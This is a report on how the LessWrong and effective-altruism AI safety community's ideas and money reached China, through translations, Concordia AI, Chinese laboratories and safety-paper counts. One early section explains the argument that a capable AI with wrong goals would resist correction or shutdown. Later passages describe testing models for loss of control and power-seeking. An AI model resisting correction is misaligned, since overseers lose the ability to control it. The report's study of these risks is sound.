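# The influence of the LessWrong and effective-altruism AI safety community outside the West

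## What is this community, and what counts as influence abroad?

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, campaigners, donors and company staff who think advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction, and work to prevent one. It grew out of two overlapping movements, the rationalist movement and effective altruism (EA). The rationalist movement formed around the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and LessWrong, the web forum he founded in 2009. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to work out how money and time can do the most good. Companies and governments in the United States and Britain, where about half of the community's members live, have since adopted some of its proposals, such as testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities before release. It is harder to establish how far these proposals have spread outside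 the West, especially in China.

### From charity to AI risk

Effective altruism began with a focus on global poverty. In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. A 2026 AFP explainer in The Standard traces the charity evaluator GiveWell back to that argument. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to launch GiveWell in 2007. They wanted to know how much good a charity did, at a time when evaluators looked mostly at overheads and executive pay. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate at least a tenth of their income.

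The same reasoning led the movement to AI. Cari Tuna, who with her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, became the movement's largest donor, told Forbes India that she picks causes by how many people a problem affects (importance), how few already work on it (neglectedness), and whether philanthropy could make headway (tractability). A risk of human extinction scores near the top on importance, especially for longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future. Fifteen years ago hardly anyone worked on AI risk, so it also scored well on neglectedness, but its tractability was doubtful.

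Yudkowsky had already been warning his readers since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and the two communities overlapped. In an early survey of 813 self-described effective altruists, LessWrong was one of the three most common places where people had first heard of the movement. In LessWrong's 2023 census, 28% of those who answered the question called themselves effective altruists and another 35% said "sorta". Effective altruism still took years to shift its priorities towards AI. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that global health and poverty dominated the early surveys. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, still resists the idea that the movement and AI safety are the same thing, but he concedes in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its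 own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis.

### What its members believe

Three claims do most of the work, and they build on one another.

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting its parameters, which are billions of numbers, until its outputs score well on some measure. They do not write its behaviour line by line. A system that scores well may have learned to do what its developers wanted, or it may have learned to do something else that gave the same results during training but gives different ones later. Alignment is the problem of making a system pursue what its developers or users intend, and the community considers it unsolved.

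The community also argues that a very capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction, even without any malice towards people, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has more resources. The community uses "loss of control" to mean the outcome in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the system. Many AI researchers think this part of the argument is speculative. Within the community, people argue more about how likely loss of control is and what to do about it. Yudkowsky is at the pessimistic end, while others are confident enough to build the technology themselves.

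These two claims lead to a demand that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or hacking into computer networks, and stop if they find one they cannot contain. A developer's written policy for doing this is called a frontier safety framework. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first prominent one in September 2023, drawing on work by the evaluation group now called METR. The timing of the tests matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because a developer cannot recall copies after release.

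### Who pays, and who works where

Tuna and Moskovitz give mainly on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco grantmaker that Tuna spun out of GiveWell in 2017 and that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building (courses, fellowships, translations and events that bring people into a research field) of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. The organisation said it was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Robinson told AFP that global health has for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI. The couple's giving up to 2025 fits that description, but if AI funding keeps growing at this rate, it may not for much longer.

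The other recurring funder is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. He expected to give $34.92 million through one round of grants in 2025, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Tallinn and twelve recommenders entered numerical estimates of how much good additional money would do at each applicant organisation, and the recommended sums came from those estimates, as the fund explained in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The *ai safety funder bulletin* describes a source of smaller grants, a fund begun in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000.

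The same donors also put money into the AI companies. Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, and in 2021 Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round, which Tallinn led. Forbes India estimated the couple's Anthropic stake at $500 million in November 2025. Tuna said they had moved it into a non-profit vehicle early that year, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency trader who was once the movement's best-known figure and is now in prison for fraud, also invested early in Anthropic.

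The personal ties to that company are even closer. Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, works there. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and was once the roommate of her brother Dario, its chief executive. Dario says he is not part of effective altruism, but EA has no membership roll or leader, so nobody can settle whether he is. The label has also become a political liability in Washington, where some of Donald Trump's advisers attack the movement by name.

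### Where the community ends

In this report, a person or organisation belongs to the community if membership, staff or funding ties them to LessWrong or effective altruism. Others who worry about AI are not included.

The distinction matters most for three scientists whom people outside the West know far better than they know Yudkowsky. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the work on neural networks that underlies today's AI. Stuart Russell co-wrote the field's standard textbook. All three have warned in public that people could lose control of advanced AI, and none of them owes his standing to the community. The worry is also older than the community. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines than people can, and added the condition that it be docile enough to tell us how to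 keep it under control.

Yet the community has funded some of these men's work. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million in 2016 to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. It and Tallinn also helped fund LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched in 2025. A Chinese professor who changes her mind after reading Hinton has been persuaded by mainstream science. But if she changes it after hearing Russell speak at a workshop that Coefficient Giving paid for, the community is partly responsible, though the argument that persuaded her may have been Russell's own.

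Industry funding also makes the community's boundary harder to draw. The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 and has more than $10 million. Its contributors include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Jaan Tallinn and foundations with no particular link to effective altruism, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' joint body. A grant from the fund is therefore weak evidence of whose ideas a researcher holds.

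Anthropic is the hardest case to classify. People and money from the community helped create it, but it is also a large commercial developer, and its rivals have business reasons to copy it. If a firm in Hangzhou models its safety policy on Anthropic's, the community's influence is at best indirect.

### How Western it is

The best count of effective altruists is a survey that members choose to answer. Of the 2,078 respondents to Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, 34.4% lived in the United States, 13.5% in Britain and 32% elsewhere in Europe. Canada and Australia account for nearly nine points of the remaining 20%, so Asia, Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and New Zealand together make up roughly 11%.

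Very few respondents were from the countries that matter most here. In a reply to a reader, the survey team said that low- and middle-income countries made up about 7% of the sample, with Brazil, India, China and the Philippines accounting for about half of that. In a sample of 2,078, that is about 145 people from all low- and middle-income countries and a little over 70 from those four, which together have more than three billion inhabitants.

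LessWrong is more American. The site's users run an unofficial census. Screwtape's *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) calls the census's demographic questions "our best view into who's using the site". The 2024 results, listed under March 2025 in LessWrong's *Surveys* index, cover 279 people. Of those who named a country, 135 (49.3%) lived in the United States, 19 (6.9%) in Britain, seven in Russia and three in India. Too few lived in China, Japan or South Korea for those countries to be listed separately. The 2023 census had 558 respondents and almost the same American share, 49.6%.

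Neither sample is random, and both probably undercount people outside the West. Elsey and Moss note that most writing on effective altruism is in English, and someone in Chengdu who follows the debate through Chinese translations is unlikely to fill in an English questionnaire. Local organisers can also raise a country's figure by urging their members to respond. Still, the undercount would have to be enormous to change the conclusion that the membership is overwhelmingly Western. If the ideas have spread in China, readers and institutions outside the membership must have been responsible for much of that spread.

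"The West" here means the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Europe, including Britain but not Russia. Everywhere else counts as non-Western, including Russia, Asia, the Gulf, Africa and Latin America. Japan and South Korea are American allies and work closely with Western governments on AI, but they count as non-Western because the question is whether an English-language movement has reached beyond the societies that produced it. Their alliances could also explain anything they do on AI safety, since their governments may be following the American government rather than responding to the movement.

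### Five levels of influence

"Influence" can mean anything from a blog post with a few hundred readers to a company that shelves a product. It helps to separate five levels, each with an invented example:

1. **Exposure to an idea.** An engineering student in Shanghai reads a translated essay on alignment.
2. **Public agreement.** A well-known professor signs an international statement that lists loss of control among the gravest risks of AI.
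3. **Lasting institutions.** A government sets up an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that studies or tests advanced AI for serious risks, and keeps funding it after its first director leaves.
4. **Written commitments.** A developer publishes a frontier safety framework that names the capabilities it will test for and what it will do if they appear.
5. **Changed conduct.** The developer runs those tests, finds that a new model gives real help with a biological weapon, and holds the model back.

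The upper levels matter more and are harder to observe. Anyone can count translations and signatures, but a decision to delay a model happens inside a company that may have good reason to keep it private. Evidence for one level is also not evidence for the next, because the levels do not always come in order. A firm may test its models carefully because a regulator requires it and never publish a framework, while another may publish an excellent framework that its engineers ignore.

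Language complicates the second level. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so an official who calls for AI *anquan* may mean preventing accidents, protecting data or protecting the state. Using the phrase does not by itself amount to agreement with the community, but referring to loss of control, or to people keeping the ability to shut a system down, comes much closer.

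### Giving credit

Suppose a developer in Beijing publishes a policy that names biological weapons as a danger, and promises to test for it. Five kinds of evidence can help show whether the community brought this about.

Timing is the easiest evidence of influence to check, and the weakest. A policy has to come after the ideas it supposedly draws on, but so did many other things. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 got companies and governments around the world thinking about AI risk at the same time, and most of them had never heard of LessWrong.

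Citation is better evidence of influence. If a policy's drafters cite Anthropic's framework or borrow its distinctive thresholds, they must have read it. But they may not have been persuaded by it, and people also cite work to appear respectable. A missing citation is only weak evidence against influence, because a Chinese author may have good reasons not to publicize the influence of an American movement.

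Contact between named people can show how an idea spread, as when an adviser met an executive and the policy took shape afterwards. This evidence is most convincing when both sides confirm the meeting, because organisations that depend on grants have an incentive to overstate their access. Funding is better documented. A grant shows that the community made some work possible, or at least easier, but funders tend to choose people who already agree with them, and the recipient might have found the money elsewhere.

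The fifth test is whether something other than the community explains the policy just as well, and it can overturn the results of the other four. The developer's scientists may have listened to Hinton or Bengio. A government may have asked for the policy, at home or at an international summit. Or the company may have acted in its own interest, because a chatbot that gives instructions for making weapons is a liability in any country. If any of these would have produced the same policy at about the same time, the community deserves at most part of the credit, however many of its members took part.

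These routes are not always independent of the community. If a Western government took advice from the community's researchers before asking foreign companies to sign safety commitments, then the government's influence is partly, and indirectly, the community's. No exact rule determines how far back to trace influence, but a workable approach is to credit the community only for links that someone can document, and to give it less credit with each further link, since other people at every stage had their own reasons to pass the idea on.

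## How did its ideas reach China?

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Many Chinese AI researchers could read the safety community's work in English. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes many of them, especially the younger ones, as "amply plugged into" the international debate on X and similar platforms. But officials and students who read English slowly depend on translations, and for several years leading effective altruists advised against translating the work into Chinese quickly.

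### The argument against translating

In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that helped to start the effective altruism movement, argued that the movement should put off most translation and wait longest with Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic. Todd had lived in China for almost a year, spoke basic conversational Chinese and had overseen the funding of a full-time researcher on the country.

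His main worry was what he called lock-in. A movement's first message in a new language stays online for years and shapes how people see it. 80,000 Hours had learned this in English. Early on it had promoted "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate, and many people still thought that was its main advice long after it had changed its mind. In China, a bad first impression also risked bringing in the censors.

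The ideas were also hard to translate into Chinese. Early translators rendered "effective altruism" as 有效利他主义 (*youxiao lita zhuyi*). To Todd, the word for altruism implied a great deal of self-sacrifice, and the whole phrase sounded foreign. It also sounded like a political ideology, since *zhuyi* is the Chinese equivalent of "-ism", as in Marxism. One candidate for "existential risk", 生存危机, differs by a single character from 生化危机, the Chinese name of the *Resident Evil* video games. Todd thought a Chinese author would do better to quote Mozi, who wrote around 400 BC about concern for all people, than Peter Singer.

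The obvious book to translate was *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism, which is mostly about charity and global health. By 2018 Todd and his colleagues thought catastrophic risks and emerging technologies were more urgent, so a quick translation would have given Chinese readers a version of effective altruism that included little about AI.

Todd's last argument was that someone deeply involved might put in ten times as much effort as a casual supporter and use it ten times as well, and so achieve a hundred times as much. He meant the figures only as an illustration, but on that reasoning he recommended personal conversations with a few people who had relevant expertise. Once a community had about 100 members, they could start drafting texts in their own language and test them on one another before publishing. He wanted them to write something new, and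 suggested they "imagine that Will MacAskill was Chinese" and ask what he would have written.

80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, a career guide from the same year, made this the organisation's advice. It warned that if the Chinese government blacklisted an organisation, the setback would be nearly irreversible, and it prioritised understanding China and building ties with a few Chinese experts over winning converts. 80,000 Hours credits the guide to Todd and Brian Tse. Tse went on to run Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation behind much of the alignment material that later appeared in Chinese.

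Several people who had tried to spread the movement outside the English-speaking world replied to Todd's post. David Moss, who later co-wrote the survey of effective altruists, thought most of the post's arguments counted against mass publicity and had little bearing on translation. He argued that organisers of small groups wanted texts to share with their members, and that a faithful translation would surely be more accurate than what each group improvised. Todd answered that one could in principle translate a text and keep it within a small circle, but "in practice people don't".

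European experience was mixed. A member of the German-speaking movement agreed with Todd, saying that the introductory books had come out in German without the more advanced material, and that journalists kept treating effective altruism as Singer's philosophy put into practice, including his views on infanticide. A Czech organiser reported that his group had managed well without waiting. He added that volunteers told to build connections first might drift away, although he accepted that China was an extreme case.

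A Chinese national living in the West broadly agreed with Todd but warned that his alternative, quiet personal outreach, might look worse to the Chinese government than a published book, because the government closely watched recruitment by foreign movements. The commenter's evidence was about ten years old and came from missionary friends whose meetings the police had monitored and kept below twenty people.

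Todd later wrote that his advice about translation probably had some influence, since people still asked him about it, and that he had become "more pro-expansion". A commenter on *Question about contacting EAs in China* (2023) claimed that his caution had delayed most such work "for many years", but named no delayed project. The commenter also called him "without doubt the most influential China expert in our community", which may well be sarcasm.

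There is better evidence that the caution spread from effective altruism to AI safety. In *Shouldn't there be a Chinese translation of Human Compatible?* (2020), a LessWrong user reported finding no Chinese edition of Stuart Russell's book and asked what was preventing one. One reply quoted Todd at length and said his arguments "apply just as strongly to EA-style AI safety". Another said that books are usually translated when a local publisher buys the rights, and suggested offering to buy a thousand copies.

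### Books and lectures

Russell's *Human Compatible* was published in Chinese as *AI新生* (roughly "AI's new life"). Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, which gives them a reason to let people correct them. A research analyst at Concordia described the book's reception in China in a reply to jskatt in *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?* (2022). Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, two leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the country's top AI laboratories, endorsed the translation in 2021. Zhang also discussed the book and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) with Russell at a prestigious Chinese conference.

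According to gpcn, in *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, the growing group of people working on China and the movement's priorities helped support this translation and that of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (*危崖*). gpcn does not say whether they gave money, advice or introductions. Even without their support, Huang and Zhang had good reason to take Russell seriously, given his standing in the field. *The Precipice* reflects the community's thinking more directly than Russell's work does. In it, Ord ranks AI above every other threat to humanity's survival this century.

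Other texts were available in Chinese by 2022. A reading list that the researcher Vael Gates compiled for AI scientists includes Chinese versions of *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, and of the *Alignment Newsletter*, in which Rohin Shah summarised new research for specialists.

Concordia brought some of these authors to a Chinese audience. In the summer of 2022 it finished what its analyst called the first lecture series on AI alignment in China. The speakers were Shah, Tegmark, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, David Krueger and Brian Christian, a science writer who wrote *The Alignment Problem*. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, was one of the community's best-known technical thinkers. Concordia also translated some English alignment texts to advertise the talks. The analyst did not say how many people attended the talks or read the translations, so the series is poor evidence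 of how much these ideas influenced anyone.

This was close to what Todd and Tse had recommended: specialised material for a small expert audience, presented by people who knew the country. It also left out effective altruism, and jskatt gave a reason for that. The Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by Sam Bankman-Fried, had picked a translation proposal as a winner of its competition for project ideas, but the proposal covered only general effective altruist concepts. A reader who started there would have to move from wanting to do good to effective altruism, then to alignment, and then to deciding to work on it. jskatt thought translating the alignment material directly would be quicker and probably less risky, because people don't need to care about the distant future to see why a powerful machine with the wrong goals is dangerous.

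By then the movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, had also come to support translation. In August 2022 it was looking for bilingual people to translate English writing on AI safety, catastrophic risk and effective altruism. Its post, now titled *Update to Open Philanthropy's Translation Program* (2023), said the lack of versions in other languages greatly limited how many people the material could reach. 80,000 Hours also changed its position, and its later guide, *China-related AI safety and governance*, lists advising on translation and publication among promising careers. gpcn still thought it wise to avoid broad outreach that would oversimplify the ideas.

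Chinese media have since picked up the community's writing without help from any of these organisations. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems overtake human researchers within about two years and may go on to destroy humanity. Within a day a Chinese technology outlet had published a summary, which the news sites Sina Finance and The Paper also carried. The summary left out everything about China, including the race with the United States that drives the plot. A full Chinese translation, apparently made with Google's Gemini, had only 105 views, but a discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew about 155,000 in its first days, and many contributors seem to have read the English original. Some took the forecast seriously, while others called it semi-science fiction or objected to its portrayal of China.

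### A sceptic's account from 2023

The most pessimistic description of these efforts came from Lao Mein, a LessWrong user in China. In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023), he reported that the forums he had found were full of expatriates and people living abroad, who wrote mostly in English and repeated Western arguments. Chinese effective altruists had spent more than five years trying to build a field, but he could not see one. He knew of only one group doing technical alignment work, and its founder was paying for it himself.

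In his follow-up, *AI Safety in China* (2023), his best guess was that 10 to 20 people in the country had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates and effective altruists, and that fewer than ten people worked on technical alignment.

Lao Mein did not think Chinese people found the danger itself absurd. His coworkers called it interesting, told him they might switch jobs if a company working on it paid well, and went back to their tasks. He blamed effective altruism, which he called a "toxic brand" in China because of the idea of altruism itself. "We hold volunteering in contempt", he told one commenter, explaining that people who worked for free looked naive, as if their labour had no market value. This goes further than Todd's worry in 2018 that the Chinese word suggested too much sacrifice. Lao Mein wanted the field to drop the movement altogether and earn respect through technical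 research. He wrote that the way to make it prestigious was to "overpay researchers and have them tell their friends".

These are the impressions of one person who was new to the subject. He had completed one semester of graduate study and was himself looking for a way into AI safety. A reader complained that the first post contained almost no evidence and no links to Chinese sources. The claims about altruism are the weakest part. Commenters on the first post who defended them relied heavily on a blog article about Chinese bystanders who failed to help accident victims, and on a notorious 2006 case in Nanjing in which a court made a man who had helped an injured woman pay her medical costs. Neither is much evidence of how a machine-learning student in Beijing would react to a paper on alignment.

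Other replies contradicted him directly. A commenter who had left China in 2015 knew many young Chinese people who wanted to do good in the world, and described giving an interview about AI safety to *Sanlian Life Week*, a Chinese magazine. The interview had more than 100,000 views on WeChat, and all the comments were positive. Zhu Xiaohu, the founder of the self-funded group, replied that its mathematical work was continuing, though slowly for lack of money. Under the second post, one reader attributed the shortage of safety work almost entirely to the language barrier and expected Chinese audiences to be about as receptive as Western ones once someone presented the arguments well. Another dismissed Lao Mein's picture of a China bent on AI supremacy as a stereotype.

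A commenter on the first post tried to solve the branding problem by rewriting the community's claims as Communist Party slogans. "We do not know how to build an AI that knows human values" became "We do not know how to build an AI with Chinese characteristics". Lao Mein advised against this. He said officials got their ideas from expert opinion, engineer friends and the general mood among scientists in a field.

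### What Chinese researchers took up

If the ideas reached China through scientists, those scientists' publications matter more than the forums. One of the earliest clear signs of influence is a 2021 article on the security risks of AGI by Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and colleagues. Gao and Huang both sat on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy. According to the Concordia analyst who replied to jskatt, they based their summary of possible alignment approaches on *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. They also cited *Life 3.0* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Christiano, Steinhardt and others about how machine-learning systems can go wrong in practice. They acknowledged that AGI safety had received relatively little attention in China and recommended "examining international discussions" of AGI policy.

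Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did more than any other book to make the community's argument about superintelligence respectable. Gao and Huang used it to organise part of their article, which is stronger evidence of influence than a passing citation. It does not show that anyone from the community approached them, because *Superintelligence* was an international bestseller and *Concrete Problems* was standard reading among machine-learning researchers. Concordia also has an interest in finding Chinese scientists who share its concerns, and its analyst was selecting the references that connected them to the West.

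Two years later, in 2023, Ji Jiaming and colleagues at Peking University published *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*. Alignment was by then a recognised subject at one of China's leading universities. Use of the word alone is weak evidence of where the interest came from, since OpenAI and much of the industry were also using it by that time.

Chinese groups' research has also moved closer to the community's concerns. In 2022 the Concordia analyst said that many Chinese safety researchers were studying robustness (keeping a system reliable when it meets unusual or hostile inputs) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). Fewer worked on how to specify a machine's goals, a more central part of the alignment problem. Chinese groups have since begun studying unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model) and the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry.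 Some test language models for signs of power-seeking or self-awareness. Much of what is called AI safety in China is probably still about stopping chatbots from inventing facts or saying something politically unacceptable.

Lao Mein's description of a field made up of expatriates was out of date within a few years, if it was ever right. In May 2024, the summary of Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China*, with Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng, described safety work as "much more advanced in China than is generally appreciated", although both guests worked for an organisation trying to advance it. The newer guide from 80,000 Hours, updated since October 2025, names the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a Peking University alignment lab among the institutions publishing research on frontier systems and the risks of AGI, often with ideas close to those of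 Western safety organisations. This resemblance does not by itself show borrowing, because researchers facing the same technical problems may arrive at similar methods on their own.

This work is growing inside universities and large laboratories, roughly where Lao Mein said a Chinese field would have to grow. His view that effective altruism had little appeal in China may therefore still be right, even though his estimate of the number of people working on safety no longer holds. Some of the community's preoccupations have also been taken up less in China than its technical problems. In *Chinese AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tse described the Chinese AI community as less focused than the American one on when AGI will arrive.

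## Who works on AI safety in China, and what ties them to the community?

Most people who publish on AI safety in China work at universities, and many of the rest work at state-backed laboratories. Few of the senior researchers seem to have entered the field through effective altruism or LessWrong. The main exception is Concordia AI (安远AI), the Beijing organisation that ran the 2022 alignment lectures. It is also the source of most of the figures on the rest of the field in China.

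In this section, a tie means a link through people or money. A tie is strong if an organisation's founders or senior staff worked in the community's institutions, or if the organisation depends on the community's grants. It is weak if the contact is limited to joint papers, shared projects or signed statements. An organisation is treated as having no tie if the only documented connection is an interest in the same problems. Citations alone do not count as a tie.

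### Concordia AI

Brian Tse, Concordia's founder and chief executive, learned the field in the community's institutions. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian Tse* (2025). He then went to Britain as a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began inside Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he consulted for OpenAI around 2019 on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. After returning to Beijing, he helped the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) develop one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution, and founded Concordia at about the same time.

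This and the career guide Brian Tse worked on for 80,000 Hours in 2018 tie Concordia strongly to the community. The tie is also current, since GovAI still lists him as an affiliate in its profile, *Brian Tse*.

According to the same profile, Tse advises the World AI Conference in Shanghai on governance, sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, and is one of the AI specialists at a think tank run by the China Association for Science and Technology. Concordia also takes part in the committees that write national standards and advises government bodies. These roles give Tse a chance to be heard, but they aren't evidence that anyone followed his advice.

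Concordia calls itself a social enterprise, an organisation that uses business methods for a public purpose, though Chinese law has no separate category for such bodies. It has offices in Beijing and Singapore, and its work covers standards and policy, help for AI developers with their safety practices, and international dialogue. Its work for developers includes a risk management framework that it wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory.

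Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees Concordia's international work, has a more academic background. She holds degrees from the London School of Economics and Peking University, where she later worked with Wang Jisi, a well-known scholar of international relations, and she is a research affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. She helped write the first international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments back the 2026 report, and scientists with no link to effective altruism wrote much of it, so her work on it ties Concordia more to mainstream science than to the community.

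Concordia publishes much of its work for foreigners. It announced its first *State of AI Safety in China* report on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. Tse handed the report to other guests at the British government's AI Safety Summit that year, and his staff briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution. New editions followed in 2024, 2025 and July 2026. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad, who helped write the latest edition, also write most of Concordia's English newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, which had reached its 31st regular brief by the end of October 2026. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that a Concordia delegation briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco that month.

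Concordia brings Western AI safety researchers' ideas to China and also explains China to those researchers. Concordia's Tse told Reuters in September 2026 that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). He may be right, but Concordia has an interest in showing that the two sides agree, because there would be less need for its work if they had little in common.

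### How Concordia counts the field

Concordia keeps a database of frontier AI safety papers to which Chinese authors contributed substantially, and described its method in the spring 2024 edition of its report. The database covers research on large general-purpose models and on AI models for science, but not safety work on smaller models. It also excludes autonomous weapons and most of what English speakers call AI security, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft.

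Concordia's researchers identify the people behind the papers by looking at each paper's last two or three authors, who have usually guided the work. In the 2024 edition, a group counted as "key" if one of these senior authors appeared on at least three papers in about a year.

By this count, Chinese researchers published an average of six papers a month over seven months of 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the following six. The number reached about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The April figure is more than nine times the 2023 average, but monthly counts vary with conference deadlines. AI research as a whole also grew over the same period, so safety's share of it may have grown much less than the number of safety papers.

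Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and spent two weeks in China in July 2026, guessed that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce somewhere between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month. China would be level with them at the low end of that range and far behind at the high end. Labenz concludes in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that the two differ by multiples, not orders of magnitude.

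The number of key groups is harder to track over time. Concordia listed 13 in October 2023 and 11 the next spring, because it had tightened its criteria for inclusion. Tse spoke of around 31 in 2025, and the 2026 report lists 28, of which 20 are at universities. The recent drop could reflect another change in criteria, so it is weak evidence that any group has stopped working on AI safety.

A less obvious limitation of the database is that Concordia based its research categories on the work of Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, one of the community's best-known organisations. The database therefore includes papers that fit a largely Western idea of AI safety. It mostly excludes research on keeping chatbots politically acceptable, which many Chinese engineers would also call *anquan*. As a result, the papers in it will tend to resemble Western work, regardless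 of where their authors got their ideas.

Concordia also regularly tests the models themselves through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform's first report covered 15 leading Chinese and Western developers in the third quarter of 2025. Concordia announced the platform on LessWrong in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, and described it as the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. It tests models for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score for what it could help someone do and a safety score for how well its safeguards hold, with risk highest when capability is high and safety is low.

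Concordia launched a second version of its platform in July 2026. The platform now covers 47 models and has added a fifth danger, manipulation. In its report on the first quarter of the year, Concordia said that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stalled. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

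In Concordia's results, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have the best safeguards, and Chinese models are generally weaker. Labenz found that Adam Gleave, whose American organisation FAR.AI tests how easily people can break models' safeguards, ranks them in much the same order, so Concordia's scores are less likely to merely reflect its sympathies. Labenz thought it significant that a Beijing-based group could publish an unflattering comparison of Chinese models, in both Chinese and English, without apparent trouble.

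### The state-backed laboratories

Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most productive of the state-backed groups. It co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers in Concordia's database and has a dedicated programme on safe and trustworthy AI. Its early work included tests for language models. SALAD-Bench includes more than 200 questions about dangers such as biological and chemical harm, malware and psychological manipulation. FLAMES checks whether a model's answers respect Chinese values such as harmony as well as the usual standards of harmlessness. In 2026 the laboratory released a safety platform called Shu'an (书安).

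Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, previously worked for years at IBM and the online retailer JD.com. At the World AI Conference in 2024 he proposed the "45-degree line", which has become the best-known idea in Chinese AI safety. It holds that a system's safety should improve as fast as its capability, so that progress follows the diagonal on a graph of the two. This is more hopeful than much of the community's writing, since it assumes that developers can keep making systems more powerful if they put enough effort into safety. According to Labenz, safety in China lags behind capability today, and people in the field there hardly dispute it.

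Zhou knows the community's research. *R²AI*, a 2025 paper with Zhou as last author, cites the Guaranteed Safe AI agenda in its opening paragraph. The agenda is a plan for making AI systems with provable limits on their behaviour, and its lead author, David Dalrymple, is well known on LessWrong as "davidad". Concordia staff also contributed to the laboratory's tests of more than 20 models across seven areas of risk. The laboratory's tie to the community is weak, because it consists of citations and joint projects, and the laboratory has its own government backing.

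The Shanghai AI Laboratory also develops the InternLM family of language models, so its safety researchers share an employer with people trying to make AI more capable. The same is true of safety researchers at BAAI.

City governments have set up more specialised bodies. Shanghai opened an AI safety and governance laboratory in July 2024, and Beijing opened one that September. At the end of the year, *AI Safety in China* reported finding no further news of the Shanghai laboratory. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on brain-inspired AI, leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He has written about "super co-alignment", in which people and AI systems adapt to each other over time, whereas most Western research treats alignment as something people do to AI systems.

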